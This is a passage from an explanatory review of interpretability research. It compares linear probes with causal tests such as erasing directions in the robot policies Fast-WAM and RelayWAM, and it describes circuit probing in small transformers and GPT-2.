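A search for the attention connections the networks need supported the same conclusion. Keeping about a fifth of the connections preserved 93.4% accuracy, and $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached the output along mostly separate routes. The networks may still compute something like the formula at the output positions, which the study did not analyze in detail. The probes were misleading about where the useful computation takes place. Darade and Thorat suggest that the unused quantities could be by-products of what Rofin and colleagues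 call circuit sharing.

### Erasing the future in two robot policies

*Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* tests whether robot policies that learn to predict the future use what a probe reads from them. One such policy, Fast-WAM, combines a video network with a network that generates actions. During training, the video network also learns to predict future frames. When the robot acts, the policy skips that prediction and relies on the video network's features of the present frame.

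Linear probes predicted the change from the present frame to a future one better on Fast-WAM than on the same policy trained without future prediction, and this gap widened with depth. But the directions to which the action objective was most sensitive contained less of this information in deeper layers. At layer 0, the eight most sensitive directions predicted the main component of the change with an R squared of 0.64, about the same as random directions with matched variance (0.66). At layer 29, the R squared was 0.41 for the sensitive directions and 0.71 for the random ones.

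For the causal test, the researchers took the future change and subtracted the part that a linear map could predict from the robot's state and actions. They then used repeated probes to erase the remainder from the features, removing 128 to 192 of 3,072 dimensions in four neighboring layers at a time. They altered only the copy of the features that the action network reads. The table shows how much Fast-WAM's actions changed, as a multiple of the difference between two ordinary runs with different random noise.

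| Layers | Future directions erased | Random directions erased |
|---|---|---|
| 8–11 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 14–17 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 18–21 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 22–25 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 26–29 | 1.06 | 0.90 |

Erasing information about the future mostly shifted the actions less than changing the random noise did, and not much more than erasing random directions did. RelayWAM, a modified version of the model, has extra layers that extract information from the video features and pass it to the action network. In RelayWAM, the same erasure shifted the actions markedly across layers 12 to 20. This positive control shows that the test can detect when a model uses the erased information.

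The future directions in Fast-WAM are better described as "almost unused" than "unused", since erasing them had the larger effect in all five rows. The test may also underestimate use in two ways. First, the action network can still read the future from the layers left intact. Second, if a forecast influences what the robot does, it will correlate with the action, so subtracting what the action predicts removes some of the information that the policy uses.

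But the policies' success rates support the main conclusion. On LIBERO-Plus, a version of the LIBERO tasks with altered lighting, camera angles and layouts, training on future prediction raised the success rate by 5.2 percentage points without the extra layers and by 15.6 points with them.

In Fast-WAM, the gap was widest in the layers where the directions the action network is most sensitive to carried the least information about the future. A large gap is not stronger evidence of use than a small one, and a gap like the one Molinari and colleagues found in OpenVLA could occur whether or not the policy uses what the probes read. Erasing the directions their probes found, and comparing the effect with that of erasing the same number of random directions with equal variance, would help show whether OpenVLA uses them.

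### Searching for the components that compute a variable

Circuit probing, introduced in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023), looks directly for the weights that produced the information, which interventions on activations don't show. The researcher chooses a variable and one attention or feed-forward block, and freezes the network's weights. Training then only selects which of the block's neurons to keep and which to switch off. Training favors small sets of neurons whose outputs are similar for inputs with the same value of the variable and different otherwise.

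In the first of two tests, a simple classifier receives one example output for each value and assigns new inputs to the nearest example. If the classifier succeeds, the researcher switches off only the selected neurons and measures how much the network's performance drops.

An ordinary probe can combine the entries of a vector in ways that the network never does, whereas circuit probing can only select from computations that the network already performs. For example, a small transformer trained to compute $(a^2+b) \bmod 113$ needs $a^2$ but not $b^2$. Linear probes still decoded $b^2$ with 100% accuracy, because each value of $b$ has its own embedding and a probe can learn to map each one to its square. Circuit probing reached 54.9%, close to the 50% expected by chance. For $a^2$, linear probes were perfect from early in training, while the accuracy of circuit probing improved gradually and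 passed 90% before the network began to generalize well.

Amnesic probing gave a wrong result here. Erasing $b^2$ hurt performance throughout training, because removing everything that predicts $b^2$ also removes $b$, which the network needs. The same problem could arise whenever a coming change depends closely on the present state, for example when a lamp's next state depends on whether it is on now.

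In GPT-2 Small, Lepori and colleagues found neurons in the attention layer of block 6 that compute whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Switching them off made the model much worse at choosing between "is" and "are", while switching off the same number of random neurons didn't hurt its performance. In the larger GPT-2 Medium, they found no such circuit for verbs but did find one for pronouns such as "themselves".

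The method provides evidence that a network computes a variable, but a failed search doesn't show that the variable isn't computed. The effect of switching neurons off is also hard to interpret when the classifier fails. The neurons selected for $b^2$ did not compute it, yet removing them ruined the network's performance. Researchers can remove a variable by switching neurons off, but they can't set it to a different value because they don't know how several circuits combine within one block.
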